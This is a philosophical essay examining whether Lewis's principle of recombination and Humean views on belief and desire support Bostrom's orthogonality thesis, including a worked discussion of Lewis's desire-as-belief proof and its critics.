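# Lewis's Principle of Recombination and Whether Any Goal Can Be Combined with Any Level of Intelligence

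## Hume's denial of necessary connections, Lewis's principle, and the claim that any goal can go with any intelligence

The principle of recombination is a thesis in metaphysics about what is possible. The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) set it out in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). Roughly, any possible thing could exist with or without any other possible thing. Lewis took the idea from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who denied that the existence of one thing, taken by itself, ever guarantees the existence of another.

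In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis, the thesis that an agent's intelligence and its final goals (what it pursues for its own sake) can vary independently, so a highly intelligent agent might want almost anything. He had artificial agents in mind, and thought the thesis helped to show where the danger in building very capable ones might lie.

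If a mind's goals and its intelligence are separate things, Bostrom's thesis looks like a special case of Lewis's principle. The resemblance may be misleading, however, and much depends on what kinds of things goals and intelligence are and on exactly what the principle allows to be combined. No published work appears to apply the principle to the thesis by name.

### Hume on objects and what they imply

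Hume arrived at his claim by asking what entitles us to infer an effect from its cause. When we see a flame, we expect heat, but Hume argues in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea* (*Treatise of Human Nature* 1.3.6) that nothing in the flame, examined on its own, guarantees the heat. "There is no object, which implies the existence of any other", he writes, so long as we consider the objects "in themselves" and look no further than our ideas of them.

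Hume argues that if flame implied heat, we could know the connection with certainty, and flame without heat would be a contradiction that nobody could conceive. But the ideas of flame and heat are distinct, and the mind can separate any two distinct ideas, so we can conceive of flame without heat. A few paragraphs later, Hume adds that forming a clear idea of something is "an undeniable argument for its possibility". Flame without heat is therefore possible, and no necessary connection holds between them.

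Hume accepted that flames go with heat, and argued that we know this from experience. We have always found the two together, and remembering this constant conjunction leads us from the thought of one to the thought of the other. Experience can show that two things always go together without showing that they must be connected.

Philosophers now use the name "Hume's dictum" for a more general claim, that no necessary connections hold between wholly distinct things. Wholly distinct things are not identical and share no part, though what else the phrase must mean is in dispute. Caulton (2024), in *Hume's dictum as a guide to ontology*, treats the passage from the *Treatise* as the canonical statement of the dictum, but points out that Hume's own concern was much narrower. Hume's "objects" are closer to what we would call events, and he wanted to show that a cause could occur without its usual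 effect. The modern claim covers everything there is. On Caulton's rendering, every consistent combination of existence and non-existence among distinct things is possible, which makes the space of possibilities "ungappy". Someone could accept what Hume wrote about flame and heat and still resist this broader claim, but Lewis accepted it and made use of it.

### Lewis and the gaps in logical space

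A possible world is a complete way things could be, including everything that exists at every place and time. Philosophers use worlds to explain claims about what must be and what might be. Bricker, in *David Lewis*, a short guide to *On the Plurality of Worlds*, explains that necessarily, all swans are birds if, at every world, all the swans there are birds, and that possibly, there are blue swans if, at some world, there is a blue swan. Many philosophers take worlds to be abstract objects. Lewis held that they are universes as concrete as ours, each with its own space and time, and that no distance or causal process connects one with another. Bricker recalls the "incredulous stares" that greeted this view.

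Recombination can interest people who don't share Lewis's theory of possibility. The principle serves a demand Lewis called plenitude, that there be enough possible worlds, and Wilson (2021) argues in *Plenitude and Recombination* that some version of this demand arises on any theory of possibility.

Lewis needed to ensure that there were enough possible worlds. If "possible" means "true at some world", a missing world turns a real possibility into an impossibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* gives the example of Algol, a pet dog who might have been a stray. On Lewis's theory, Algol might have been a stray only if some world contains a stray dog very like Algol. To guarantee that there are such worlds, Lewis first thought of requiring that every way a world could be is a way that some world is. But he also held that a way a world could be is a world, so the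 requirement amounts only to the claim that every world is identical to some world. As Lewis remarked, that would be true if there were seventeen worlds, or one, or none. According to Wilson, Peter van Inwagen had noticed the problem in 1980.

Lewis therefore needed a principle that had some content and would help to secure "no gaps in logical space". He proposed recombination, the principle that anything can coexist with anything else and that anything can fail to coexist with anything else. The second half is a general form of Hume's denial of necessary connections.

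Lewis gives an example for each half of the principle. If there could be a dragon, and there could be a unicorn, but there could not be a dragon and a unicorn side by side, that would be an arbitrary gap in what is possible. It would also be a gap if there could be a talking head attached to the rest of a living human body, but not a talking head apart from any such body. Lewis presents these as cases where a restriction would be intolerable and expects the reader to agree, without giving an argument in the strict sense.

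The first half of Lewis's principle has a condition, that things can coexist at least if they occupy different positions in space and time. Cameron (2008), in *Recombination and Intrinsicality*, takes this to mean that they must share no parts. An example from Schwarz (2007), in *The Principle of Recombination for Individuals*, shows why some such condition is necessary. Kreuzberg is a district of Berlin. If a world could contain any number of copies of each, there would be a world with exactly three copies of Berlin and two of Kreuzberg. But every copy of Berlin contains a copy of Kreuzberg, so no such world is possible. Lewis never meant to deny the necessary connections between a whole and its parts.

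#### Duplicates

The principle as stated so far cannot be quite what Lewis meant, because on his view a thing exists in a world by being part of it, and nothing is part of more than one world. The dragon in one world can therefore never stand next to the unicorn in another, but something exactly like the dragon can.

To make "exactly like" precise, Lewis uses the notion of an intrinsic property, one that a thing has in itself, whatever else exists. Being square is intrinsic, but being the tallest tree in North Carolina is not, since a tree could become the tallest when someone cuts down a taller one fifty miles away. A duplicate of a thing has exactly the same intrinsic properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis's Metaphysics*, Lewis connects both notions to "perfectly natural" properties, perhaps including electric charge. The pattern in which the most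 basic things have these properties fixes what everything else is like. Two things are duplicates if they share all their perfectly natural properties and, if they have parts, the properties and arrangement of those parts also match. A property is intrinsic if duplicates never differ in whether they have it. *David Lewis's Metaphysics* acknowledges that these definitions are tightly circular, with each of the three notions explained through the others.

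In these terms, the two halves become claims about worlds that don't use the word "can". For any two parts of any worlds, some world contains duplicates of both. For any two distinct parts of one world, some world contains a duplicate of one and no duplicate of the other. Lewis's informal version is that "patching together parts of different possible worlds yields another possible world." On the broader version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for any objects at all, some world contains any number of duplicates of each, in any spatiotemporal arrangement. Lewis adds the proviso "size and shape permitting" to exclude combinations too large or too awkwardly shaped for any possible spacetime to hold.

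Stating the principle in terms of duplicates also lets Lewis avoid a problem that Cameron describes. Many philosophers think that you could not have existed unless your parents had existed too. That looks like a necessary connection between distinct people, and so like a counterexample to Hume. But having those parents is not an intrinsic property of you. A duplicate of you, matching you in every intrinsic respect, could have no parents, or could exist in a world that contains nothing else. The principle therefore covers only which kinds of things, intrinsically described, can exist together or apart, and not what could have happened to a particular individual. This limit matters little for the question about goals, because people who ask whether a superintelligence could care only about paperclips don't have a particular superintelligence in mind.

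Recombination works only with what some world already contains, so Lewis did not think it yields every possibility. In letters that Wilson quotes, Lewis allows that there is a world with five-dimensional spacetime but would not want recombination alone to commit him to it, and he grants that recombination will not produce properties wholly alien to the things one starts from. He also worries about values of a magnitude that happen never to occur in some world, like a missing shade of blue. Lewis was not thinking of intelligence, but the same worry applies if intelligence comes in degrees. Recombining the faculties of actual minds, each taken whole, would never produce a faculty of reasoning better than the best that exists. To apply the principle to superintelligence, one must either assume that such reasoning is possible, or recombine much smaller parts and argue separately that the result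 would reason that well.

### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom opens his paper by warning against taking human minds as a guide to all minds. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in the space of all possible minds, although they strike us as about as different as two people can be. Their brains have the same architecture and are made of the same types of neuron. Every highly intelligent creature we know belongs to this one small cluster and cares about food, injury, offspring and reputation. This is a constant conjunction in Hume's sense, and it does not show that an artificial mind would have to share any of those concerns.

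Bostrom's thesis is that "more or less any final goal" is compatible in principle with "more or less any level of intelligence". He pictures intelligence and final goals as the axes of a graph, where each point stands for a possible agent. His examples are agents that want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the digits of pi for ever, or to maximise the number of paperclips. He says "more or less" because he admits some weak constraints, mostly to do with very simple minds and very complicated goals.

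Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, the capacity for instrumental reasoning, meaning skill at prediction, planning, and finding means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers build more into it. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because his thesis requires only that such a man could still be superb at predicting and planning. The narrow definition makes the thesis easier to defend, but it also limits what a defence would achieve. A philosopher who holds that a fully rational being must care about morality can accept the thesis and reply that the paperclip maximiser is not fully rational.

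Bostrom explains in a footnote that he is claiming only that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, not that it would be easy to give a superintelligent system whichever goal its makers chose. Lewis's principle has a similarly wide scope, since logical space includes worlds with quite different laws of nature. We therefore cannot infer from recombination alone which minds engineers are able or likely to build. If the principle supports Bostrom's thesis, it supports it only as a claim about logical possibility, which is how Bostrom states it.

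Bostrom argues that any goal can go with any level of intelligence mainly by observing that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. He also remarks that one can "easily conceive" of a machine that cares only about sand grains, which is much closer to Hume's inference from conceivability to possibility than to anything in *On the Plurality of Worlds*. He draws support, without relying on it, from a different doctrine of Hume's, that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. He cites a 1988 paper by Lewis on motivation, but he does not argue from recombination.

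### An argument from recombination

The argument that would connect the two runs as follows.

1. Wholly distinct things combine freely: duplicates of them can exist together, and each can exist without the others, size and shape permitting.
2. Final goals and reasoning capacities are wholly distinct things.
3. Therefore any final goal can go with any level of reasoning capacity in a single agent.

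Step 1 is Lewis's principle, limited to what the argument uses. Step 3, called "free pairing" below, is Bostrom's thesis without the words "more or less": one agent can combine any goal with any level of capacity. Neither Lewis nor Bostrom states step 2 in this form or derives free pairing from steps 1 and 2.

The argument is attractive because it would establish that any goal can go with any level of intelligence from a principle that is not specifically about minds. Someone who believes that a sufficiently intelligent being would be bound to acquire decent goals, and not just very likely to, asserts a necessary connection between a level of reasoning and a goal. Lewis's principle rules out such connections between wholly distinct things, so the objector has to reject the principle or explain why a goal and the capacity to pursue it are not wholly distinct. Without the principle, a defender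 of the claim would have to answer each proposed connection separately.

Step 2 is one place where the argument can go wrong. A dragon and a unicorn are two animals, and each could have its own place. A goal and a talent for planning are not obviously things in that way, and look more like states or properties of an agent. Even if each is a physical state with a location in a brain or computer, the two might overlap, as Berlin and its district Kreuzberg do, and so not be wholly distinct. Having a goal might also partly consist in being able to pursue it. Bostrom allows that an agent's motivations may need some integration with its decision-making to count as its motivations. He treats this as a minor qualification, but someone who doubts step 2 may see it as the start of an objection.

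The inference to step 3 can fail even if step 2 is true. Recombination implies only that duplicates of a goal and a capacity can exist in the same world, whereas free pairing requires that a single agent can have both. The actual world has contained both Benny Hill's goals and Hannah Arendt's powers of reasoning, but it does not follow that any possible person could have had both. To get from Lewis's principle to free pairing, one needs a reason to think that a duplicate of the goal and a duplicate of the capacity could be the goal and the capacity of the same mind.

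Philosophers have noticed the same difficulty in cases that don't involve minds. When a reader asked why putting red things together could not produce a red twelve-sided object, Schwarz (2007) replied that recombining individuals settles only which kinds of things can coexist. Adding a clause that allows any spatial arrangement solves this case but not every case. If a particle's mass is independent of its spin, there should be a possible particle for every combination of the two, but rearranging particles cannot produce a single particle with the required mass and spin. Bricker makes a related complaint about larger creatures. Most of us are confident that flying pigs are possible, and recombination seems to be the reason, but a flying pig is not a pig with wings stuck on. If the principle applies here at all, it applies to genes or atoms, and then our confidence should depend on whether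 being a pig is a matter of how such parts are arranged.

One way to close the gap is to adopt a recombination principle for properties. Caulton defends something of this kind for physical theories. Suppose two objects each have magnitudes *f* and *g*, whose possible values form the sets *F* and *G*. An object cannot have two values of *f* at once, just as it cannot be red all over and green all over. But each object may take any value of *f* together with any value of *g*, which makes |*F*|²|*G*|² possibilities for the pair. For one object the number is |*F*| × |*G*|. Bostrom's graph shows this case, with goals for *F* and levels of intelligence for *G*, so five goals and four levels would give twenty possible agents. But the formula applies only to magnitudes that vary independently, and whether goals and levels of intelligence do so is the question at issue.

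The alternative is that an agent's goals and level of intelligence depend on how its many smaller parts are arranged, so they are more like being twelve-sided than like mass or spin. This seems the more plausible view of both brains and computers. Recombination then applies to the parts, and it guarantees a possible world for any arrangement of them that fits in a spacetime. It does not establish that any of those arrangements would be an agent with a given goal and a given level of intelligence. Showing that requires describing an arrangement and explaining why it would have both.

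## The case that goals and reasoning abilities are distinct existences

Philosophers who ask whether parts of a mind can exist separately have mostly asked about beliefs and desires. A final goal is something like a desire, and a reasoning capacity produces mostly beliefs, about what will happen and what different actions would lead to. Someone defending step 2, the premise that final goals and reasoning capacities are wholly distinct, can therefore start with the case that beliefs and desires are distinct, and then ask how much of it also applies to goals and reasoning capacities.

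The case that goals and reasoning abilities are distinct existences comes from Hume. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) describe him as being as wary of necessary connections among psychological states as among external events. On their reading, he denied that any belief rationally requires a matching desire, even in a perfectly rational agent. Michael Smith and Lewis gave the view its modern defences. Smith appealed to people who lose their motivation but keep their convictions, and Lewis used the mathematics of probability.

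### Passions that represent nothing

In *Treatise* 2.3.3 Hume calls a passion an "original existence". His "passions" include anger and fear as well as desire and aversion. On his theory, a belief is a lively idea, and ideas are copies, so a belief can be false if it does not match its original. A passion is not a copy of anything. Hume says that being angry no more refers to another object than being thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall does. Truth and falsehood depend on whether copies agree with their originals, so a passion can be neither true nor false, and therefore cannot be contrary to reason. Hume concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

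Hume admits that we call some passions unreasonable. A man may fear something that does not exist, or choose means that will never achieve his end. In both cases Hume puts the fault in the judgement that accompanies the passion.

Together with what Hume wrote about flame and heat, this passage suggests an argument for step 2. If a passion contains no copy of anything else, then examining it on its own reveals no connection to any belief or ability, and we should be able to conceive of it with or without them. Hume does not spell this out, since his aim in 2.3.3 is to show that reason cannot move us by itself or resist the passions.

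The weak point is Hume's claim that passions represent nothing. Someone who wants paperclips differs from someone who wants staples, and the obvious way to describe the difference is by what each desire is about. Smith and Lewis both treat desires as directed at propositions, that is, at ways things might be. A weaker version of Hume's claim survives, because wanting more paperclips is not claiming that there are more, so the desire still cannot be false. But an agent with a desire about something must have whatever it takes to represent that thing. An agent that could not tell paperclips from pebbles could hardly want paperclips in particular.

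Modern Humeans therefore tend to keep the separation and drop the blankness. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, explains "distinct existences" as the claim that the existence of a belief does not imply the existence of a desire, or vice versa. Two people with the same beliefs may act very differently if their desires differ, and people with the same desires may act differently if their beliefs differ. Sinhababu adds that Hume also held that reasoning alone cannot produce a new desire from any combination of beliefs. Step 2 does not depend on this stronger claim. Even if reasoning could produce desires, and very capable reasoners tended to acquire certain ones, it could still be possible for one of them not to.

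### Imagining a brilliant paperclip maximiser

Hume's test of whether two things are separate is whether we can conceive of one without the other, and most people can easily picture a brilliant machine that cares only about paperclips. A critic can reply that being able to picture something is weak evidence that it is possible. We can also, in a sense, picture a being that reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which it thinks never happened, but we would expect its reasoning ability to lead it to the right conclusion there too. Perhaps when we picture the paperclip maximiser, we combine the brilliance and the obsession without asking whether the brilliance would have ended the obsession.

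If this point is about what is likely, it does not count against free pairing. A superb reasoner with one blind spot is improbable but seems possible, since an injury or a perverse designer might produce one. If a paperclip maximiser is possible in the same way, that is all free pairing requires.

The objection is stronger if the critic means that the imagined reasoner is impossible and that we fail to notice because we have only half imagined it. That is true of some reasoners, such as a being that predicts everything as well as the evidence allows but rejects evolution. Once we fill in the details, we have to give up one of these two stipulations. If the being doesn't use the theory, it will make mistakes about which genes two species share, which fossils lie in a layer of rock, and how bacteria will respond to a new drug. If it gets all of these right by using the theory every time, it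 is hard to see in what sense it rejects the theory.

The paperclip maximiser holds up better under the same treatment. It correctly predicts the fossils, the bacteria and what moral philosophers will say to one another, and its plans succeed. However much detail we add, we find no prediction that it gets wrong, or plan that it bungles, because it wants paperclips. This is not a proof, since people imagining in good faith can miss a contradiction. Many of us can picture a village barber who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves, and notice the contradiction only when someone asks who shaves the barber. But the critic now has to name a task at which the maximiser must fail.

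The obvious candidate is the task of finding out what is worth pursuing. Suppose there are facts about this, and a good enough reasoner discovers them as it discovers facts in mathematics. The maximiser will then come to believe that paperclips are worthless. Whether it can go on making them depends on whether a belief about what is good can exist without the desire that normally goes with it. If it can, the maximiser can know that its goal is worthless and still pursue it. If it cannot, a reasoner who misses no facts cannot be a paperclip maximiser, and the case was indeed only partly imagined.

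### Direction of fit, besires and depression

Smith's answer begins with a distinction between two ways a state of mind can relate to the world, which philosophers call a difference in direction of fit. Suppose you believe that the front door is locked and want it to be locked, but then find it open. You should give up the belief, because beliefs are supposed to fit the world. You still want the door locked, so you look for the key, because acting on a desire means changing the world to fit it.

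Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, explains how Smith turned the metaphor into a definition. A belief that *p* tends to go out of existence when the subject perceives that not-*p*, whereas a desire that *p* tends to survive that perception and dispose the subject to bring *p* about. Smith then argues that having a reason that moves you involves having a goal, that a goal is a state which the world must fit, and that only desires are states of that kind. It follows that a belief can never move anyone without a desire, which is the Humean theory of motivation.

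Smith's definition does not require a desire to feel like anything, so it is easy to apply to an artificial agent. Some philosophers find this account too thin. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, recalls Warren Quinn's example of a man who switches on every radio he can find but gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. We hesitate to say that he *wants* the radios on. Sinhababu holds that a desire necessarily causes pleasure when its satisfaction comes to seem more likely. On that view, a machine that turned everything into paperclips without any pleasure would have no desire for paperclips, though it might still have a final goal in Bostrom's sense. This requirement would limit which beings can have desires, but it would not tie particular desires to particular levels of intelligence.

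Opponents of the Humean theory have an understandable motive. Moral judgements look like beliefs, because we argue about them and take some to be true and others false, but they also seem to move people. If beliefs cannot motivate by themselves, it is hard to see how one state could do both. Some philosophers therefore propose that a moral judgement is a single state with the characteristics of both a belief and a desire. According to *The Many Faces of Besire Theory* (Edwards 2011), J. E. J. Altham coined the name "besire" for such states in 1986. The parts of a besire are meant to be inseparable, unlike a belief and a desire that happen to occur together.

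If there are besires, single states that are both beliefs and desires, then step 2 is doubtful. Believing that cruelty is wrong and wanting there to be less of it would be necessarily connected, but this would not violate Hume's dictum, because they would not be distinct. A reasoner able enough to arrive at the belief would already have the desire.

Smith replies that a state with both directions of fit is "plain incoherent", because when the person perceived that not-*p*, the state would have to tend both to disappear and to endure. Bromwich and Holton each point out that this confuses two contents. In Holton's example, a person who believes that racism is wrong has no desire to make it the case that racism is wrong. She wants there to be less racism. Her state could, without incoherence, disappear if someone showed her that racism was not wrong, but survive and keep motivating her when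 she learned how much racism there was. Holton thinks this leaves only an appeal to economy, on which we have no reason to believe in besires as well if ordinary beliefs and desires explain everything that besires would explain.

Smith's argument from depression is harder to dismiss. He says it is commonplace that depression can remove all of someone's motivation while leaving her evaluative outlook intact. A depressed doctor may believe just what she believed last month about how much her patients need her visits, yet not be moved to leave the house. If her belief had been a besire, she could not have kept the belief and lost the desire. *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg 2024) lists weakness of will, apathy, addiction and compulsion as the other conditions that Smith treats in the same way.

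Bromwich objects that Smith asserts this without arguing for it. Ordinary experience tells us only that depressed people *say* they hold the same moral beliefs and are not moved, not whether they still fully believe and understand what they say. She cites clinical studies which found that depressive episodes bring irrational thoughts and an unduly negative view of oneself, one's surroundings and one's future. Reports of missing desires are not entirely reliable either. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* describes how people deny wanting to go to the pub when they mean only that other considerations heavily outweigh the desire, and deny wanting to go to work when they mean that it gives them no pleasure. The depressed doctor may likewise still want to see her patients, even if exhaustion outweighs the desire.

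Both objections weaken the depression case as evidence that moral belief sometimes occurs without motivation, but they do less against the claim that it could. If every depressed patient who lost her motivation also turned out to think badly, that would be a constant conjunction, from which Hume argued we cannot infer necessity. Bromwich could answer that the connection holds by the nature of belief, so whatever state remains in a person who is not moved at all is not full moral belief. That may be right, but then we need to know what the unmoved person lacks. Strandberg mentions the possibility that we classify a judgement as moral only if motivation accompanies it, though he does not think this explains the connection Smith has in mind. If it were the whole explanation, the necessity would be like that of bachelors being unmarried. The paperclip maximiser could then have a state that matched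 moral belief in everything except motivation, and could use it to predict and persuade as well as anyone; we would just have to call it something else.

Bromwich holds that all beliefs motivate. It is hard to make sense of someone who believes that flatback turtles are endangered but says no when a colleague asks whether she knew, expects no article to mention it, and draws no conclusions about marine turtles in general. On this view, believing something partly consists in being disposed to act, think and feel as if it were true. This need not threaten free pairing, even though an agent with more true beliefs would have more sources of motivation, because a belief disposes its owner to act as if its content *is* the case, not to bring that content about. A conservationist and a poacher both act as if flatback turtles are endangered, but the conservationist may try to protect them while the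 poacher raises his prices. Only beliefs with an evaluative content, such as the belief that adultery is wrong, would motivate agents with different goals to act alike, and there the dispute is again the one about besires.

Smith's view is hard to use in support of the claim that any goal can go with any degree of rationality. He holds that beliefs and desires are distinct, but also that an agent is irrational if she believes she has reason to do something and does not desire to do it. As Strandberg explains, Smith analyses the belief as one about what she would desire if she were fully rational, so lacking the desire makes her state of mind incoherent by her own standards. Smith also claims that fully rational agents would converge on the same desires. Strandberg doubts that Smith has established that moral judgements are both objective and motivating in this way. If Smith is right, however,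 there can be a strong rational connection between distinct states, and a fully rational paperclip maximiser may be impossible even though a supremely capable one is not. Any goal can then be combined with any level of intelligence only because Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence excludes Smith's kind of coherence.

### Lewis's proof against desire as belief

Lewis tried to show that even rational agents cannot have desires that simply follow their beliefs about the good. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1988) begins with a philosophy department choosing between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is quite the opposite, but a slightly better philosopher. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good. The anti-Humean says that a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that you had a warm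 desire for Neiss's company and a cold desire to hire the best candidate, and you acted on the cold one.

To settle the matter, Lewis wanted a version of the anti-Humean view precise enough to test, and he used decision theory to get one. Decision theory represents a rational agent's state of mind with two functions. P gives her credence in each proposition, a number from 0 to 1 for how confident she is that it is true. V gives the value she places on each proposition's being true. That value is an average over the ways the proposition might come true, weighted by how likely each way is given that the proposition is true. If hiring Meane would turn out either well or badly, V for hiring Meane lies between the values of the two outcomes, closer to the value of the outcome she thinks more likely.

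Write A° ("A halo") for the proposition that A is good. Lewis's Desire-as-Belief thesis is that, for every proposition A,

V(A) = P(A°).

On this thesis a rational agent wants A exactly as much as she is confident that A is good. Goodness is treated as all or nothing, and V, which measures desire, runs from 0 to 1 so that it can equal her credence. The thesis has to hold for every credence function, because the anti-Humean claims that the connection between desire and belief is necessary, so new evidence could not break it.

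Lewis's first proof was algebraic and rather hard. In 1996 he published a sequel in which he called it "needlessly complicated" and gave a simpler one, which several of his critics have since set out. It starts from what happens when the agent learns that A is true. V(A) was already an average over the ways for A to be true, weighted by their probabilities *given A*. Learning A does not alter those weights, so V(A) stays the same. But by Desire-as-Belief V(A) must equal her credence in A° both before and after she learns A, and afterwards that credence is P(A° | A), the probability of A° given A. Therefore

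P(A° | A) = P(A°).

A and A° must be probabilistically independent under every credence function the agent might rationally have. But an ordinary piece of evidence can destroy that independence. Suppose A is the proposition that the department hires Meane, and A° is the proposition that hiring him would be good. You give A a credence of 0.5 and A° a credence of 0.4, and the two are independent. A reliable colleague then tells you only that either the department is hiring Meane or it would be good to hire him. The table shows your credences before and after.

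| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, and hiring him is good | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| Hired, and hiring him is not good | 0.3 | 3/7 |
| Not hired, though hiring him would be good | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| Not hired, and hiring him would not be good | 0.3 | 0 |

The colleague has ruled out the last row, so you divide its 0.3 among the other rows in proportion to their probabilities. Your credence that hiring Meane is good rises from 0.4 to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The probability that it is good given that he is hired stays at 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, because the evidence ruled out none of the rows in which he is hired. The two numbers were equal before you updated and now differ, so the thesis no longer holds for you.

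The failure does not depend on these particular figures, because the proof works whenever all four combinations of A and A° have positive probability, as Williams (2010) notes in *Counterfactual desire as belief*. He says that if the thesis could survive only by ruling one of them out completely, it would already have failed. Hájek and Pettit add that weakening the equation to near-equality or proportionality does not help, because evidence can drive the two sides far apart in either direction.

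Lewis concluded that a defender of the thesis must give up either Desire-as-Belief or the standard rule for learning from evidence, and that the rule should stay. If he is right, his equation cannot hold for an agent that updates perfectly on its evidence. This matters for orthogonality because it counts against the idea that better reasoning would bring an agent's desires more closely into line with its beliefs about the good.

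### Replies to the proof

Several critics attack the assumption that learning A leaves the desire for A unchanged. Bradley and List (2008), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, were among the earlier ones. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, argue that the assumption conflicts with the theory that Lewis was using, due to Richard Jeffrey, on which V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. A tautology is never news, so its value is constant. But the value of a tautology is also the average

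V(A) · P(A) + V(not-A) · P(not-A),

and as P(A) approaches 1 this average approaches V(A). So as you become certain that A is true, your desire for A has to approach the value of a tautology. The department's decision to hire Meane may delight you today, and in a year's time it will be old news.

Part of this dispute is over which quantity should be called desire. In Williams's presentation of the proof, the agent's credences change but the values she assigns to fully detailed possibilities do not. V(A) then measures how good things would be if A were true, and learning that A is true gives her no reason to revise it. The simple thesis fails either way, because Bradley and Stefánsson refute every version with only two levels of goodness without assuming that learning A leaves the desire for A unchanged. They defend a more complicated thesis, with many levels of goodness, which they show to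 be consistent as long as the content of propositions about value does not stay fixed.

Hájek and Pettit develop that last idea. Lewis assumed that A° is the same proposition for every agent at every time. But if the meaning of "A is good" depends on the state of mind of whoever is thinking it, then A° may change whenever the agent's credences change, and a mismatch need not arise. Lewis had anticipated this reply. He said that if there is a new A° for every state of mind, we need only some proposition whose probability happens to equal V(A), and "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory".

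Hájek and Pettit reply that some respectable theories of ethics already make "good" shift in this way. On the view that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, "this is good" means "I approve of this", so an agent's credence that something is good might well match her desire for it. But this connection between desires and evaluative beliefs puts no limit on what an agent can want. A paperclip maximiser that used "good" in the subjectivist's sense would correctly call paperclips good.

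Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, claims that Lewis's proof against Desire-as-Belief is unsound. Let H be the proposition that something good happens. It is trivially good that something good happen, so if Desire-as-Belief is true, a rational agent gives H a value of 1 and its negation a value of 0. From this and the averaging rule for V, Campbell derives that P(A°) must always equal P(H | A), the probability that something good happens given A. On his account, P(A°) is therefore a conditional probability. Learning A cannot change it, because it is already conditional on A, so Lewis was not entitled to treat A and A° as overlapping regions that evidence could reshape separately.

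But for any fixed proposition that overlaps A in the ordinary way, there are credences like those in the table, and updating on the colleague's remark is a permissible way to change them. To block this argument, Campbell has to say that A° is not an ordinary proposition. He acknowledges that Lewis had argued in the 1970s that no proposition could have a probability that always matched a conditional probability in this way, but regards those results as controversial. They are, but if they are correct, they refute the thesis even if Campbell's reply blocks the first argument.

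Williams thinks the most natural assumption to resist is that an agent could learn any given proposition and nothing else. It may be impossible to learn a purely factual report about A without changing any of one's views about which things are good, in which case some of the updates Lewis relied on would not be coherent ways of learning. Even if a colleague reported only the facts about A, on this view nobody could rationally accept the report without also rethinking its bearing on value. Williams considers this a promising objection but does not develop it in that paper. He does argue that defenders of the thesis gain nothing by switching to causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about and ignores what it is merely evidence for. The original proof fails under causal decision theory, but he can construct a similar one for several standard formulations of the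 theory.

So the simple thesis seems to be false, at least if "good" has a fixed meaning. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, this helps the Humean less than Lewis supposed. The thesis concerns what rationality requires, and a Humean can accept, as Smith does, that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to go together. Beliefs and desires would still be distinct existences, because irrational agents could have one without the other. By the same reasoning, refuting the thesis does not establish that they are distinct, though it does remove one account of how they might be connected.

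### Desires that every rational agent must have

In the 1996 sequel Lewis discussed another way of being an anti-Humean and made no attempt to refute it. He called it Desire by Necessity. Let G be the proposition that something objectively good happens. The thesis is that, for every rational agent,

V(A) = P(G | A).

On this view, a rational agent wants A to the extent that A would make it likely that something objectively good happens. Lewis's proof does not apply to this equation, because both sides are already conditional on A. If G replaces "hiring Meane is good" in the table, your desire for his appointment is 0.4 both before and after the colleague speaks. Campbell reports that Lewis called the thesis a "comparatively simple and unproblematic" version of anti-Humeanism. When another critic, Huw Price, suggested that an anti-Humean could equate desire for A with the probability that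 A is good *given A*, Lewis answered that this was Desire by Necessity in another form. He agreed that it was anti-Humean, but not in the way he had set out to refute.

Campbell makes sense of this by distinguishing two claims a Humean might believe. The first is that a rational agent's beliefs do not determine what she desires. The second is that rational agents with the same starting credences and the same evidence can value different things. Lewis's proof concerns opponents who deny the first claim and accept the second. Desire by Necessity is incompatible with both, and Campbell suspects that Lewis did not address it because he thought it had no real chance of being true.

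This matters for the question about goals and intelligence because the second Humean belief is very nearly the orthogonality thesis. Campbell distinguishes the claim that for each rational agent there is some G by which she measures outcomes from the claim that there is some G by which every rational agent measures outcomes. The first claim is harmless to the orthogonality thesis, since the paperclip maximiser has its own G, to do with paperclips. The second puts one ultimate good at the root of every rational agent's desires, which is what Desire by Necessity asserts. Anyone who thinks that a sufficiently rational being would have to abandon paperclips should assert it too. So even if Lewis's proof is sound, it does not refute the view that a defender of free pairing most needs to refute.

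Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that Humeans and anti-Humeans alike should accept that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. He shows that this is consistent with decision theory, and Williams observes that it can be defined entirely in terms of the agent's beliefs, including her beliefs about how good each complete outcome is. But *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, which treats Broome's thesis and Lewis's as one, proves that the thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. A defender could give up one of the other conditions. So decision theory currently does not rule out the idea that all rational agents share an ultimate desire, but it gives no positive reason to believe it.

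### From beliefs and desires to capacities and goals

In one respect, the framework Lewis used looks very favourable to free pairing. The value V(A) of a proposition A changes as the agent's credences change, so these values correspond to desires of every kind, including desires for mere means. The value she gives to each complete possibility stays fixed, which makes it the natural counterpart of a final goal. Any assignment of these fixed values can go with any credence function, and together they determine a coherent V. An agent who ranks possibilities by the number of paperclips in them can have exactly the same beliefs as one who ranks them by the happiness in them.

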